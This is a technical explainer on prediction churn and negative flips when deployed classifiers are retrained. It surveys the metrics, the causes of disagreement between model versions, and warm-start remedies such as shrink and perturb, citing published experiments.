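# Updating deployed classifiers: the tradeoff between stable predictions and new learning

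## Counting the predictions that change when a classifier is retrained

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a file to "malicious" or "harmless". Engineers train one by adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits a collection of examples labelled with the correct class. As more labelled examples accumulate after launch, the team that runs the classifier periodically trains a replacement on the larger collection. The replacement is usually more accurate, meaning that it classifies a larger share of test inputs correctly, but it also tends to misclassify some inputs that its predecessor got right.

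Here, the old model is the version in service before an update, and the new model is its intended replacement. Stability means keeping earlier behaviour, and plasticity is the capacity to learn from new data; both terms come from research on networks that learn one task after another. Redeploying the old model gives perfect stability but no learning. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that pushing a new model too hard toward the old model's predictions inhibits learning, while ignoring those predictions puts no limit on how many of them change. How bad the tradeoff looks depends a good deal on how one counts the changes.

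### Four outcomes for each input

Running both models on the same labelled test set places each input in one of four cells. The letters stand for shares of all test inputs, so they add up to 1.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | both right (R) | negative flip (N) |
| **Old model wrong** | positive flip (P) | both wrong (W) |

The old model's accuracy is R + N and the new model's is R + P. Subtracting one from the other removes R:

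new accuracy − old accuracy = P − N

The change in accuracy is therefore only the difference between the rates of positive and negative flips, either of which may be large. A gain of one percentage point can come from one positive flip and no negative flips per hundred inputs, or from ten positive flips and nine negative flips.

Churn is the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes. Every flip in the table changes the predicted class, so churn is at least P + N. With more than two classes it can be larger, because both models can be wrong about the same input but predict different classes, as when the old model labels a dog a fox and the new one labels it a wolf. Churn is also at least as large as the change in accuracy, which is the difference between P and N and so can't exceed P + N.

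Adam and colleagues call a change from one wrong label to another benign, as when a dog labeled "fox" is relabeled "wolf". They exclude such changes from "relevant churn", their term for the negative flip rate described below. This is reasonable when a person reads the output and would reject either label. It is less safe when another program corrects the old model's habitual mistakes, because a rule that changes "fox" to "dog" won't correct "wolf".

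### From 90% to 91%

*Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, largely at Google, works through an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. The number of predictions that change in such an update can fall anywhere between the following extremes.

| Share of all inputs | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90% | 81% |
| Negative flips | 0% | 9% |
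| Positive flips | 1% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 0% |
| Churn | 1% | 19% |
| Chance that a given disagreement favours the new model | 100% | 53% |

The last row matters for deciding whether the new model is better. Only inputs on which the models disagree provide evidence of that, and somebody must label each one to find out which model was right. If the new model were no better than the old one, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses give eight or more heads about 5.5% of the time and nine or more about 1% of the time. At the customary 5% threshold, ten labelled disagreements therefore confirm an improvement only if the new model is right on at least nine of them. With 1% churn it is right on all ten, so ten labels are enough.

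With 19% churn, the new model wins any given disagreement with probability 10/19, or 52.6%. Out of 1,000 disagreements, it needs 527 wins to pass the same test and can expect about 526. The expected result therefore just reaches the threshold at almost 1,000 labels, the number that Cormier and colleagues give. A team that stopped there would have roughly even odds of confirming a real improvement. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3,900 labels, by the usual normal approximation.

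Even a fixed test set may contain too few disagreements to evaluate a small change. If changing one feature alters the predictions on 0.1% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 will contain only about ten disagreements. Practitioners therefore often run both models on a very large pool of unlabelled inputs (a billion in Cormier and colleagues' example) and pay people to label only those on which the predictions differ. This works because churn, unlike every other measure in this section, needs no labels. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) also compares models without labels. It recommends training one extra copy of a model on a resampled training set and treating the predictions on which the copies disagree as the ones most at risk from the next retraining. On eight held-out datasets, this ranking found more of the predictions that eventually changed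 than ranking by a single model's entropy, which measures how evenly its output probabilities are spread over the classes.

Every unnecessary prediction change can make live experiments longer or more expensive, in addition to the cost of labelling. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) note in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that offline accuracy is often not enough to justify a launch, so companies also compare the candidate with the production model on real traffic. These experiments also often need human judges wherever the two models differ.

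### Rates that count only the losses

The most common measure of harm is the negative flip rate (NFR), which is negative flips divided by all test inputs, the cell N in the table. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same small image-recognition network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rates were almost the same, 30.24% and 30.29%, but the NFR was 6.44%. Since accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, positive flips must have come to 6.39%, so nearly 13% of the images changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

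NFR has an awkward dependence on accuracy. It can never exceed the new model's error rate, so a new model that makes few mistakes will score well even if its mistakes have nothing to do with the old model's. Yan and colleagues correct for this with the relative NFR:

relative NFR = NFR ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

Relative NFR divides the observed NFR by the NFR expected if the two models erred independently. For the two ResNet-18 runs, the expected NFR is 0.6976 × 0.3029, or 21.1%. The observed NFR is 6.44%, which gives a relative NFR of 30.5%, so the retrained network produced slightly less than a third of the negative flips expected from independent errors at the same accuracies.

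The correction can change which method looks best. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues trained the old model on half the images in each class and the new one on all of them, then compared two ways to reduce negative flips. One was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained models. The other was a form of distillation, which trains a model to match another model's output probabilities or its logits (the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities), usually alongside the true labels. The ensemble had the lower NFR, 2.75% against 2.85%, but the higher relative NFR, 16.88% against 16.09%, because it made fewer errors overall and so had less room for negative flips. The plain rate matters to someone who has to answer complaints about new mistakes, but the relative rate is a fairer guide to whether a method makes models more consistent rather than just more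 accurate.

Both rates ignore positive flips. A team that redeployed the old model unchanged would score zero on each, so an NFR means little without the accuracies of both models. The rates also don't distinguish between very different kinds of update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds classes, and results from Yan and colleagues are consistent with this. When they went from 500 classes to 1,000, the NFR on images from the original 500 was 8.05%. Accuracy on those images fell from 80.70% to 76.35%, so only 3.70% were positive flips. Most of the damage was therefore already visible in the accuracy figures, which was not true of the two ResNet-18 runs.

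An overall flip rate doesn't show which kinds of input are affected. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tested this with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They enlarged its training set but reversed the labels of some reviews containing the word "comedy", as might happen if a program collecting reviews misread one website. When they reversed between 40% and 47% of those labels, the new model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on reviews containing "comedy". At 47%, these reviews made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when no labels were reversed. Reading the flipped reviews would have exposed the problem, which checking accuracy class by class would have missed.

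### Churn at equal accuracy

Methods that reduce churn often reduce accuracy too, so comparing them on both measures seldom shows which is best. Jiang and colleagues proposed a single number, churn at cold accuracy. The baseline is a cold start, which means training the new model from fresh random weights without using the old model. For any other method, they try a range of settings, discard those less accurate than the cold start, and report the lowest churn among the rest.

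In an experiment averaged over 100 runs, researchers trained an old model on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and new models on those images plus 1,000 more. Churn, the share of predictions that differed between the old and new models, was 52.01% with a cold start, which trains the new model from scratch. It fell to 47.57% with a warm start, which trains the new model from the old model's weights, and to 29.13% with distillation using the old model as the target. The tiny training sets help explain why even the lowest figure is so high.

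The rule reflects Jiang and colleagues' view that, in practice, few teams will accept lower accuracy in return for less churn. A hospital or a bank might, and for them the score leaves out the relevant part of the curve. The score also doesn't distinguish a method that comfortably beats the cold start's accuracy from one that barely matches it, and it counts both corrected mistakes and new ones as churn. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, warm starting never reached cold-start accuracy, so it has no score there, however few predictions it changed. Because the settings are chosen using test results, which a team would not have in full before a launch, the published values are slightly too favorable to methods with many settings to choose from.

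### Converting scores that use a different denominator

Some papers divide negative flips by the inputs that the old model got right, where NFR divides by all inputs. The practice goes back to Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), and to the workshop version of that work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, R ÷ (R + N). Srivastava and colleagues use the same score under the name backward trust compatibility, or BTC. One minus the score is the share of correct answers lost, and multiplying by the old model's accuracy restores the usual denominator:

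NFR = (1 − BTC) × old accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues report an update to a character-recognition model with a BTC of 89% and an old accuracy of 64%. The new model got 11% of the old model's correct answers wrong, which gives an NFR of about 7% (0.11 × 0.64). They also report backward error compatibility (BEC), the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. Multiplying the share of errors that the old model didn't make by the new error rate should give the same NFR. The BEC was 71% and the new accuracy 77%, which gives 6.7% (0.29 × 0.23), the same to within rounding. Accuracy rose by 13 points despite the 7% of negative flips, so about 20% of the characters were positive flips.

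This check does not always succeed. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regressions on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 70.5%, BTC 94.5% and BEC 78.3%. The BTC score gives an NFR of 3.9% and the BEC score gives 6.4%. Rounding cannot explain that gap, so it is better to quote the two scores as published than to derive a rate from either. The experiment does show that negative flips occur without new data, even in a model as simple as logistic regression. The flips tended to occur where the models had low confidence, though some occurred on confident predictions. As the experimenters compared more pairs, the number of applicants affected at least once levelled off at around 800, or 40.5% of the test set.

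The conversion also requires the old model's accuracy, which some papers don't report. Bansal and colleagues trained an old classifier on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a model ranks cases, not how often its yes-or-no decisions are right. For hospital deaths, logistic regression improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on this measure, but the compatibility score was 0.40, meaning the new model misclassified 60% of the cases the old one had got right. If the old model had been right about 70% of patients, 42% of all patients would be negative flips, and the new model could be right about at most 58%. The new model may therefore have ranked patients better but made worse decisions at the cut-off, which makes the low score weaker evidence about updates that raise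 accuracy.

### Programs and people that rely on the old model

A classifier is usually part of a larger system, where its output may feed a search index, a set of hand-written rules or another model. Yan and colleagues say that companies update deployed networks only sporadically, despite a steady stream of better ones, because updates risk breaking such systems. This delay is another harm of negative flips, and none of the rates above measure it.

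Srivastava and colleagues built an example around the character-recognition update. An accounts department scans receipts and checks the company names against a blacklist of known fakes, such as "G00gle" spelled with zeros. The old model was trained on a fifth of the available data, correctly labelled. The new one was trained on all of it, but with some look-alike characters mislabelled, 0 with o and i with l, as hurried human labellers might do. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case l from 77% to 17%. Accuracy also fell on the capital Z, from 79% to 21%, although its labels had not been altered.

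From these figures they estimated how often the blacklist would fail, assuming that one misread character lets a name through. After the update, the estimate rose from 55% to 86.4% for "Nlke" and from 85.3% to 99% for "G00gle". The blacklist hardly worked before the update, so these losses are not realistic for an accounts department. But even a rule that worked well before an update can fail afterwards if somebody tuned it to the old model's strengths. It can fail on exactly the inputs it was written for, while the model's engineers see a clear improvement.

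People adapt to a model in much the same way. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate, but its errors fall on the elderly. At most 2% of patients can be negative flips, but they are elderly patients, whose predictions she has stopped checking.

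The experiment measured this effect with a game, using players hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Players labeled a series of objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents when it was right and cost 16 cents when it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so always accepting its advice had an expected value of zero, the same as always computing the answer. To make money on average, players had to learn when Marvin failed. Its failures followed a rule they could discover from visible features, such as "blue and square".

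After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the rule that determined when Marvin erred stayed the same. For another, it became narrower, for example "small, blue and square", so players already knew to expect every remaining error. A third group got a rule that introduced new errors. Players whose update introduced no new errors did better than before. Those who met new errors did worse than players who had received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin, even though it was now more accurate. Their performance dropped at the update and then settled as they relearned.

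The pay scheme partly explains the result. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn at most 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better model could therefore add at most 15 cents, less than the 16 cents a player lost by accepting one wrong recommendation. Bansal and colleagues chose these stakes to imitate settings such as medicine, where a wrong decision does far more harm than a right one does good. With smaller penalties for mistakes or a larger gain in accuracy, the result could be reversed. The players also had no expertise to draw on, because the true labels were random by design, whereas a doctor might notice that a recommendation looked odd.

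Relearning is likely to be slower outside the game, since users may not realise that anything has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs using one of two face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. The experimenters switched between the models at random from trial to trial. The older model returned 378 candidate faces per search on average, and the newer one returned 20. After each trial, participants were asked whether the model had changed since the previous trial. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a switch in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of the cases where it had not.

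*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier user research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people revise their trust from one answer to the next, with no model update involved. Across 7,200 trials, 240 participants learned whether an AI's answer had been correct and then stated how accurate they expected it to be in future. In 67.3% of trials, the stated figure did not change. Biswas and colleagues note that some of this may be due to rounding or small changes of mind that people did not report. If even part of it is real inertia, users may keep relying on the old model's strengths for some time after the new model has lost them.

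## Why two versions of a model disagree

An update changes several things at once. A cold start gives the new model different random initial weights, and the training examples usually come in a different order. The training set is also a different sample, with its own unusual cases and labelling mistakes, and the added examples may contain information that was missing from the old data. The purpose of the update is to learn this new information, but all of the changes alter predictions. Researchers measure the effect of each factor by retraining a model with only that factor changed.

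### Retraining on the same data

Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their initial random weights. Both classified 78.3% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. Because the networks were equally accurate, replacing one with the other would produce as many positive flips as negative flips, so at most 5.2% of the images could be negative flips. Yan and colleagues take 5.2% as the NFR, which assumes that the two networks never gave different wrong answers to the same image.

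Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 3%, probably because AlexNet was right mainly about easy images, which ResNet-152 also gets right. Swapping one network for an equally good one can cause as many negative flips as a large upgrade.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, looked for the source of this disagreement. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 five times in each of several settings, and accuracy stayed close to 91.7% throughout. On ordinary processors, churn was 7.96% when runs differed in their initial weights, the order of the images and the random distortions applied to them. Repeating the order and distortions left churn at 7.87%, while repeating only the initial weights lowered it to 5.74%. Repeating all three brought it to zero. On graphics processors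 (GPUs), which do most training, repeating all three still left churn of 3.7% because GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. Within 100 training steps, these tiny differences had led to different weights.

They also trained a model ten times independently on each of five image collections. They report churn separately for images that a model got right and images it got wrong. The last two columns below, calculated from those figures, show how much of the churn consists of negative flips.

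| Images | Error rate | Churn | Negative flips | Two different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 26.7% | 26.8% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 39.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 15.5% |

On ImageNet, both versions were wrong in about 40% of their disagreements. If the same holds for the ResNet-152 pair, its negative flip rate (NFR) was closer to 3% than to 5.2%.

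For the two CIFAR collections, churn almost equals the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found the same pattern in many small image networks and attributed it to calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that, for some group of images, 70% of retrained networks answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". If the networks taken together are calibrated, 70% of those images are cats and 30% are dogs, so the correct label behaves like the answer of one more network. Two networks agree on such an image with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and a network agrees with the correct label equally often, so churn and error are both 42%.

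Churn doesn't match the error rate on ImageNet and iNaturalist, where it is only about two thirds as high. The networks repeat one another's mistakes on these datasets more often than they would if calibration held, so a team can't infer its churn from its error rate.

The same experiments compared the effect of changing the training data with the effect of randomness in training. When two networks learned from entirely different images, they disagreed at a rate equal to the error rate or up to about 11% above it. When they learned from the same images and differed only in initial weights or image order, the disagreement rate was still between 77% and 100% of the error rate. Replacing every training image therefore added little to the disagreement that randomness already caused.

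None of this makes one run lastingly better than another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that accuracy over 1,000 trainings on ImageNet varied about as much as luck would produce among equally good networks. The runs differed by more than luck would explain on images unlike the training data, so the choice of run can still matter when conditions change after launch.

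*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models trained on the same data can disagree if training involves chance and the class of models is not convex. A large neural network has many best fits, and chance determines which one training reaches. Simpler models are less prone to this disagreement. Logistic regression, for example, has a single best fit, which a deterministic solver finds every time.

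Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained both types of model 100 times, on simulated cases and on the records of heart-attack patients. In one arm they drew a new training sample each time, and in the other they kept the same sample and changed only the random seed. For the neural networks, a new seed changed individual risk estimates about as much as a new sample did. With 5,000 simulated training cases, average accuracy was between 74.0% and 74.1% for every type of model, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference in stability.

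### Flips during a single training run

Predictions also change while a single model is training. A forgetting event occurs when a network classifies a training example correctly after one epoch (a pass through the data) and incorrectly after the next. Adam and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which only about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images had no forgetting events. They also cite Srivastava and colleagues, who found that the examples whose predictions flip most during training tend to be the ones that flip between versions.

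Adam and colleagues suspected that training steps which help most examples harm a few. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise its loss fastest. (Loss is the measure of error that training reduces.) A training step moves the weights against g, the average of these gradients. Gradient compatibility is the cosine of the angle between the average and the gradient gᵢ of one example:

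compatibility = ⟨g, gᵢ⟩ ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖gᵢ‖)

The angle brackets denote the dot product and the bars denote length. If the result is negative, a small step lowers the average loss but raises the loss on example i. To prevent that, Adam and colleagues replaced g with the closest vector g̃ that harms no example:

minimise ½‖g − g̃‖², subject to ⟨g̃, gⱼ⟩ ≥ 0 for every example j

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two examples are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The average gradient is (1.5, 1). Its dot product with the second gradient is −0.5, so an ordinary step would increase the loss on the second example. The closest permitted vector is (1.25, 1.25), whose dot product with the second gradient is zero. Its dot product with the first is 6.25, down from 7, so the loss on the first example falls a little more slowly.

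They tested this on 1,000 house-number images from SVHN, using all the images in every step so that image order had no effect. The constrained steps eliminated nearly all incompatible gradients. Up to about epoch 6,000, both training methods produced similar numbers of negative flips between consecutive epochs. After that, the number rose rapidly under ordinary training, and the constraint prevented many of these flips. Some still occurred, even though the total loss fell steadily and both networks eventually classified every training image correctly.

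One reason is that the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Consider a photograph of a dog:

| | Dog (correct) | Fox | Wolf | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| After the step | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The loss has fallen because the probability of the correct class, "dog", rose from 0.40 to 0.44. But the probability of "fox" rose more, as that of "wolf" fell, and the prediction changed from right to wrong. This can happen only while the correct class has a probability below one half. It can't happen with two classes, because a correct prediction already has a probability above one half, and a lower loss means that this probability has risen.

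A second remedy, which Adam and colleagues tested on 100 handwritten digits, did worse. It removes from each training step the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. This barely reduced the number of flips, and the network no longer reached full accuracy on its training images.

They conclude that eliminating negative flips from a single model's training is infeasible, and therefore argue for keeping the old model in service beside the new one. The experiment supports this less than it appears to. Both networks ended up classifying every training image correctly, so later training had reversed every negative flip counted. Users see only the finished model's predictions on inputs outside the training set, where the experiment did not measure flips. The experiment does show how a model can start misclassifying an example it previously got right, even without bad data or an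 excessive step size.

### Models that are almost equally accurate

If many models fit the data about equally well, an update may just replace one with another. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set contains every model of a given type whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a baseline model. Its ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two of its models disagree.

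Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, asked whether a team could use this set to identify in advance which predictions an update would change. They prove that churn between the baseline and any member is at most twice the baseline's error plus ε. This bound is loose. For the two ResNet-152 networks, it allows churn of up to 43%, but actual churn was 10.4%. They also show that choosing a different random run as the old model does not lower expected churn, so a team gains nothing by searching for a better random seed before launch.

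Their experiments used census, credit and mortgage records. They approximated the Rashomon set by retraining the old model with different random choices, then compared its ambiguity with the churn from two updates. The new model was trained on all the data in both updates, while the old model was trained on half of it in the large update and 95% in the small one. The figures below are for an ordinary neural network.

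| | Census | Credit | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 4.7% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Churn, small update | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Share of that churn inside the ambiguous group | 73% | 85% | 78% |
| Churn, large update | 5.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Share of that churn inside the ambiguous group | 58% | 47% | 68% |

For small updates, retraining in advance flagged most of the predictions that later changed, but by these figures only a quarter to a half of the flagged cases changed. For large updates, it missed a third to a half of the changes. On the census and mortgage data, the large update changed more predictions than the ambiguous group contained, although Watson-Daniels and colleagues say that ambiguity tends to exceed churn.

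The mortgage figures are also hard to reconcile. If 2.1% of cases are ambiguous and 4.2% change, at most half of the changes can be ambiguous cases, not 68%. Measuring ambiguity looks useful for choosing which cases to check before a routine update, but unreliable for forecasting how many predictions a major update will change.

The researchers also tried a network designed to recognise when an input is far from its training data. It was less stable, with ambiguity between 10% and 14%. Its uncertainty estimates helped identify its own unstable predictions but were little use for finding the ordinary network's.

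### A different sample from the same population

In scientific work the training set is often small, so the choice of examples matters more. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, from May 2026, measures this effect on nine collections of molecules and materials, each with 304 to 4,658 training examples. For each collection, the researchers trained ten networks to predict a yes-or-no property, such as whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain. Each network was trained on a separate bootstrap sample, which has as many examples as the original set but is drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all.

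Two such networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. Where one class was much rarer than the other, predictions for the rare class were two to four times as unstable. More data helped only a little; on one collection, churn fell from 18.2% with 200 molecules to 16.1% with 968.

The sample seems to have caused most of this. Averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample from different initial weights should cancel much of the effect of those weights, but it changed churn by no more than 0.6 points on eight of the nine collections. With the image networks, by contrast, random initial weights alone produced nearly as much disagreement as entirely new data. The relative size of the two effects evidently depends on the model and the data, so a team has to measure it on its own system.

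The churn figures probably overstate how much a routine update would change predictions. Two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original examples, but a team that adds data usually keeps all its existing examples.

Two remedies worked, and both vary the training sample. Bagging trains several networks on separate bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. With five networks, it cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, but took five times the computation. The researchers' own method, twin-bootstrap, is a variant of co-distillation that trains two networks side by side on different samples and adds a penalty when their predictions differ. It cut churn by a median of 65% with about twice the computation of one network, and it outperformed five-network bagging on five of the eight collections not used for tuning. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points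 on a collection about the heat stability of porous materials. The penalty also needs retuning for each type of network. At the original setting, an image network lost 26 points of accuracy.

The study checks for fragile predictions by looking for disagreements with one extra network. This check beat a single model's entropy by 1 to 13 points. The tenth of cases with the most disagreement contained 25% to 60% of all flips, compared with 21% to 47% for the tenth with the highest entropy.

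With one extra network, reviewing the top 30% of cases catches 48% to 83% of flips. The range in the study's summary, 58% to 100%, required all ten networks. Those networks also supplied the flips to be found, so that range is an upper bound on what to expect. Entropy requires no extra training, so training another network is hard to justify where the two methods differ by only a point or two.

### Avoidable churn and the price of improvement

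Whether an update has to change more predictions than its accuracy gain requires depends on which inputs the model can distinguish. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 photographs, 50 of dogs and 50 of wolves. The old version labels them all dogs, and the retrained version labels them all wolves. The update corrects 50 predictions (positive flips) and makes 50 correct ones wrong (negative flips), so accuracy stays the same. Keeping the old label would have been just as accurate, so this churn is avoidable in principle.

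Now suppose that 60 of the photographs show wolves, and that only the larger training set makes this clear. Switching to "wolf" corrects 60 predictions and makes 40 others wrong. A model that cannot distinguish the photographs cannot make the 60 corrections without the 40 new errors. Avoiding these negative flips would require a feature that separates the two animals.

The loan and census experiments suggest that most churn can be avoidable. The ordinary network ranked cases about equally well with half the data or all of it, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 each time. The large update still changed 4% to 6% of predictions, apparently for almost no overall gain.

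Such churn is harder to avoid in practice than in principle. Repeating every random choice eliminated churn only when the data was identical, and an update by definition has new data. Reusing the initial weights alone removed only slightly more than a quarter of the churn in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CPU runs. Pulling the new model toward the old one's predictions affects both groups of photographs in the same way. It loses nothing where the evidence is evenly split, but among the other hundred photographs it saves the 40 correct answers by giving up the 60 corrections.

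## Starting from the old weights

A warm start begins training from the old model's final weights rather than its initial random weights. The two models are identical before training, so churn starts at zero and every changed prediction comes from the new training. The old model already fits most of the enlarged training set, so the new training should need only small adjustments and finish sooner than a cold start.

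Han, Park and colleagues (2026) give this expectation some theoretical support in *FIRE*. They prove that if two networks have the same design, their features (the quantities that the inner layers compute) can differ by at most a constant times the distance between their weights. One factor in that constant is S^(ℓ−1), where ℓ is the number of layers and S is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input. With 18 layers and S = 2, this factor alone is about 131,000, so the guarantee is very loose for a deep network. A small shift in features can also change the prediction for an input near the boundary between two classes. How much a warm start helps therefore has to be measured, and the first experiments found that it lowered accuracy.

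### The accuracy that a warm start can lose

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split training images into two random halves. They trained a model on the first half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on all the images, which is called a warm start. For comparison, they trained a fresh model on all the images. The table gives their results with the Adam optimiser, a widely used training procedure that adapts the step size for each weight. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the gain from the extra data the warm-started model achieved.

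| Data and model | Half the data | All data, warm start | All data, cold start | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 31.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 35% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 36.0% | 36.1% | 39.4% | 3% |
| SVHN, three-layer network | 67.5% | 69.4% | 76.7% | 21% |
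| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 75% |

For the three-layer network on CIFAR-10, doubling the data after a warm start barely helped. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, warm starting appears harmless only for ResNet-18 with this optimiser. The same network lost 1.9 points with plain gradient descent, and the three-layer network lost 7.3 points with Adam. Logistic regression lost at most 0.9 points on any dataset, as expected of a model with a single best fit.

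A warm-started ResNet-18 fitted its training images as well as one trained from scratch but was less accurate on images outside the training set. A few passes through the first half of CIFAR-10 were enough to lower the final accuracy. The drop in accuracy was smaller when the first round included a larger share of the final data, which is encouraging for teams that add a few per cent at a time. But when Ash and Adams added 1,000 images per round and warm-started every round, the accuracy gap between warm and cold starts widened as the data accumulated.

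Ash and Adams examined the gradients to find out why warm-started networks are less accurate. By the end of the first round, the network fits the old images almost perfectly, so they produce small gradients, while the new images produce much larger ones. The early steps of the second round therefore depend mostly on the new images. In a cold start, all the images are new to the network, and it learns from them together. Ash and Adams suggest that this imbalance makes a warm-started network learn differently, though their measurement shows only that the imbalance and the lost accuracy occur together.

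They also tested whether better training settings would solve the problem, trying every combination of four batch sizes (images per training step) and three learning rates (the size of each step) across the rounds of training. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of a cold start, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Training had closed the gap by erasing the old solution, which most likely also removed the reason to expect similar predictions. Three standard ways to discourage overfitting, including a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy in some settings but did not remove the gap.

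### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, shrink and perturb, changes the old weights once, before training resumes:

starting weight = α × old weight + noise

Here α is the fraction of the old weight that is kept. With α = 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and with α = 0 only the random noise remains, as in a cold start.

Shrinking makes the network less confident while leaving its predictions alone. This is exactly true of a simple network whose layers replace negative values with zero (the ReLU function) and add no constants. If it has L layers, shrinking multiplies every logit by α^L. Take three layers, α = 0.6 and an image with logits of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes, the first being correct:

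| | Logits | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 5, 2, 1 | 94% | 0.07 |
| Shrunken weights | 1.08, 0.43, 0.22 | 51% | 0.67 |

The order of the classes is the same, so the prediction doesn't change. But the loss on this familiar image is now ten times as large, and the image again has a substantial influence on training. After shrinking the weights, Ash and Adams measured gradients of similar size from old and new images. Larger networks don't satisfy the exact conditions, but a ResNet's accuracy suffered only when Ash and Adams shrank its weights drastically.

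The noise is the scaled-down weights of a new random network. Adding it after shrinking the old weights often improved accuracy and shortened training. Adding noise without shrinking worked poorly. In one test, a cold start reached 55.2% accuracy in 34 minutes and a plain warm start reached 50.8% in 14 minutes. Adding enough noise to raise the warm start to 54.4% increased its training time to 165 minutes, because that much noise also damages what the network has learned. Shrinking only the last layer also failed.

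In the test with 1,000 new images per round, α = 0.6 with a little noise matched the accuracy of a cold start and trained much faster. Smaller values of α gave higher accuracy but trained more slowly. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test with half the data and then all of it, and found that the benefit varied by network. Shrink and perturb worked well on VGG-16, a large image network, sometimes beating a cold start, but helped smaller networks only slightly. Penalties on the weights made most of the small networks more accurate than a cold start but did not improve VGG-16.

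Ash and Adams measured accuracy and training time, but not how many predictions changed. Shrinking the weights keeps the old predictions only until training resumes, and is meant to make the network easier to change after that. A team that adopts it to save computation may therefore see more churn than it would with a plain warm start.

### Later explanations and remedies

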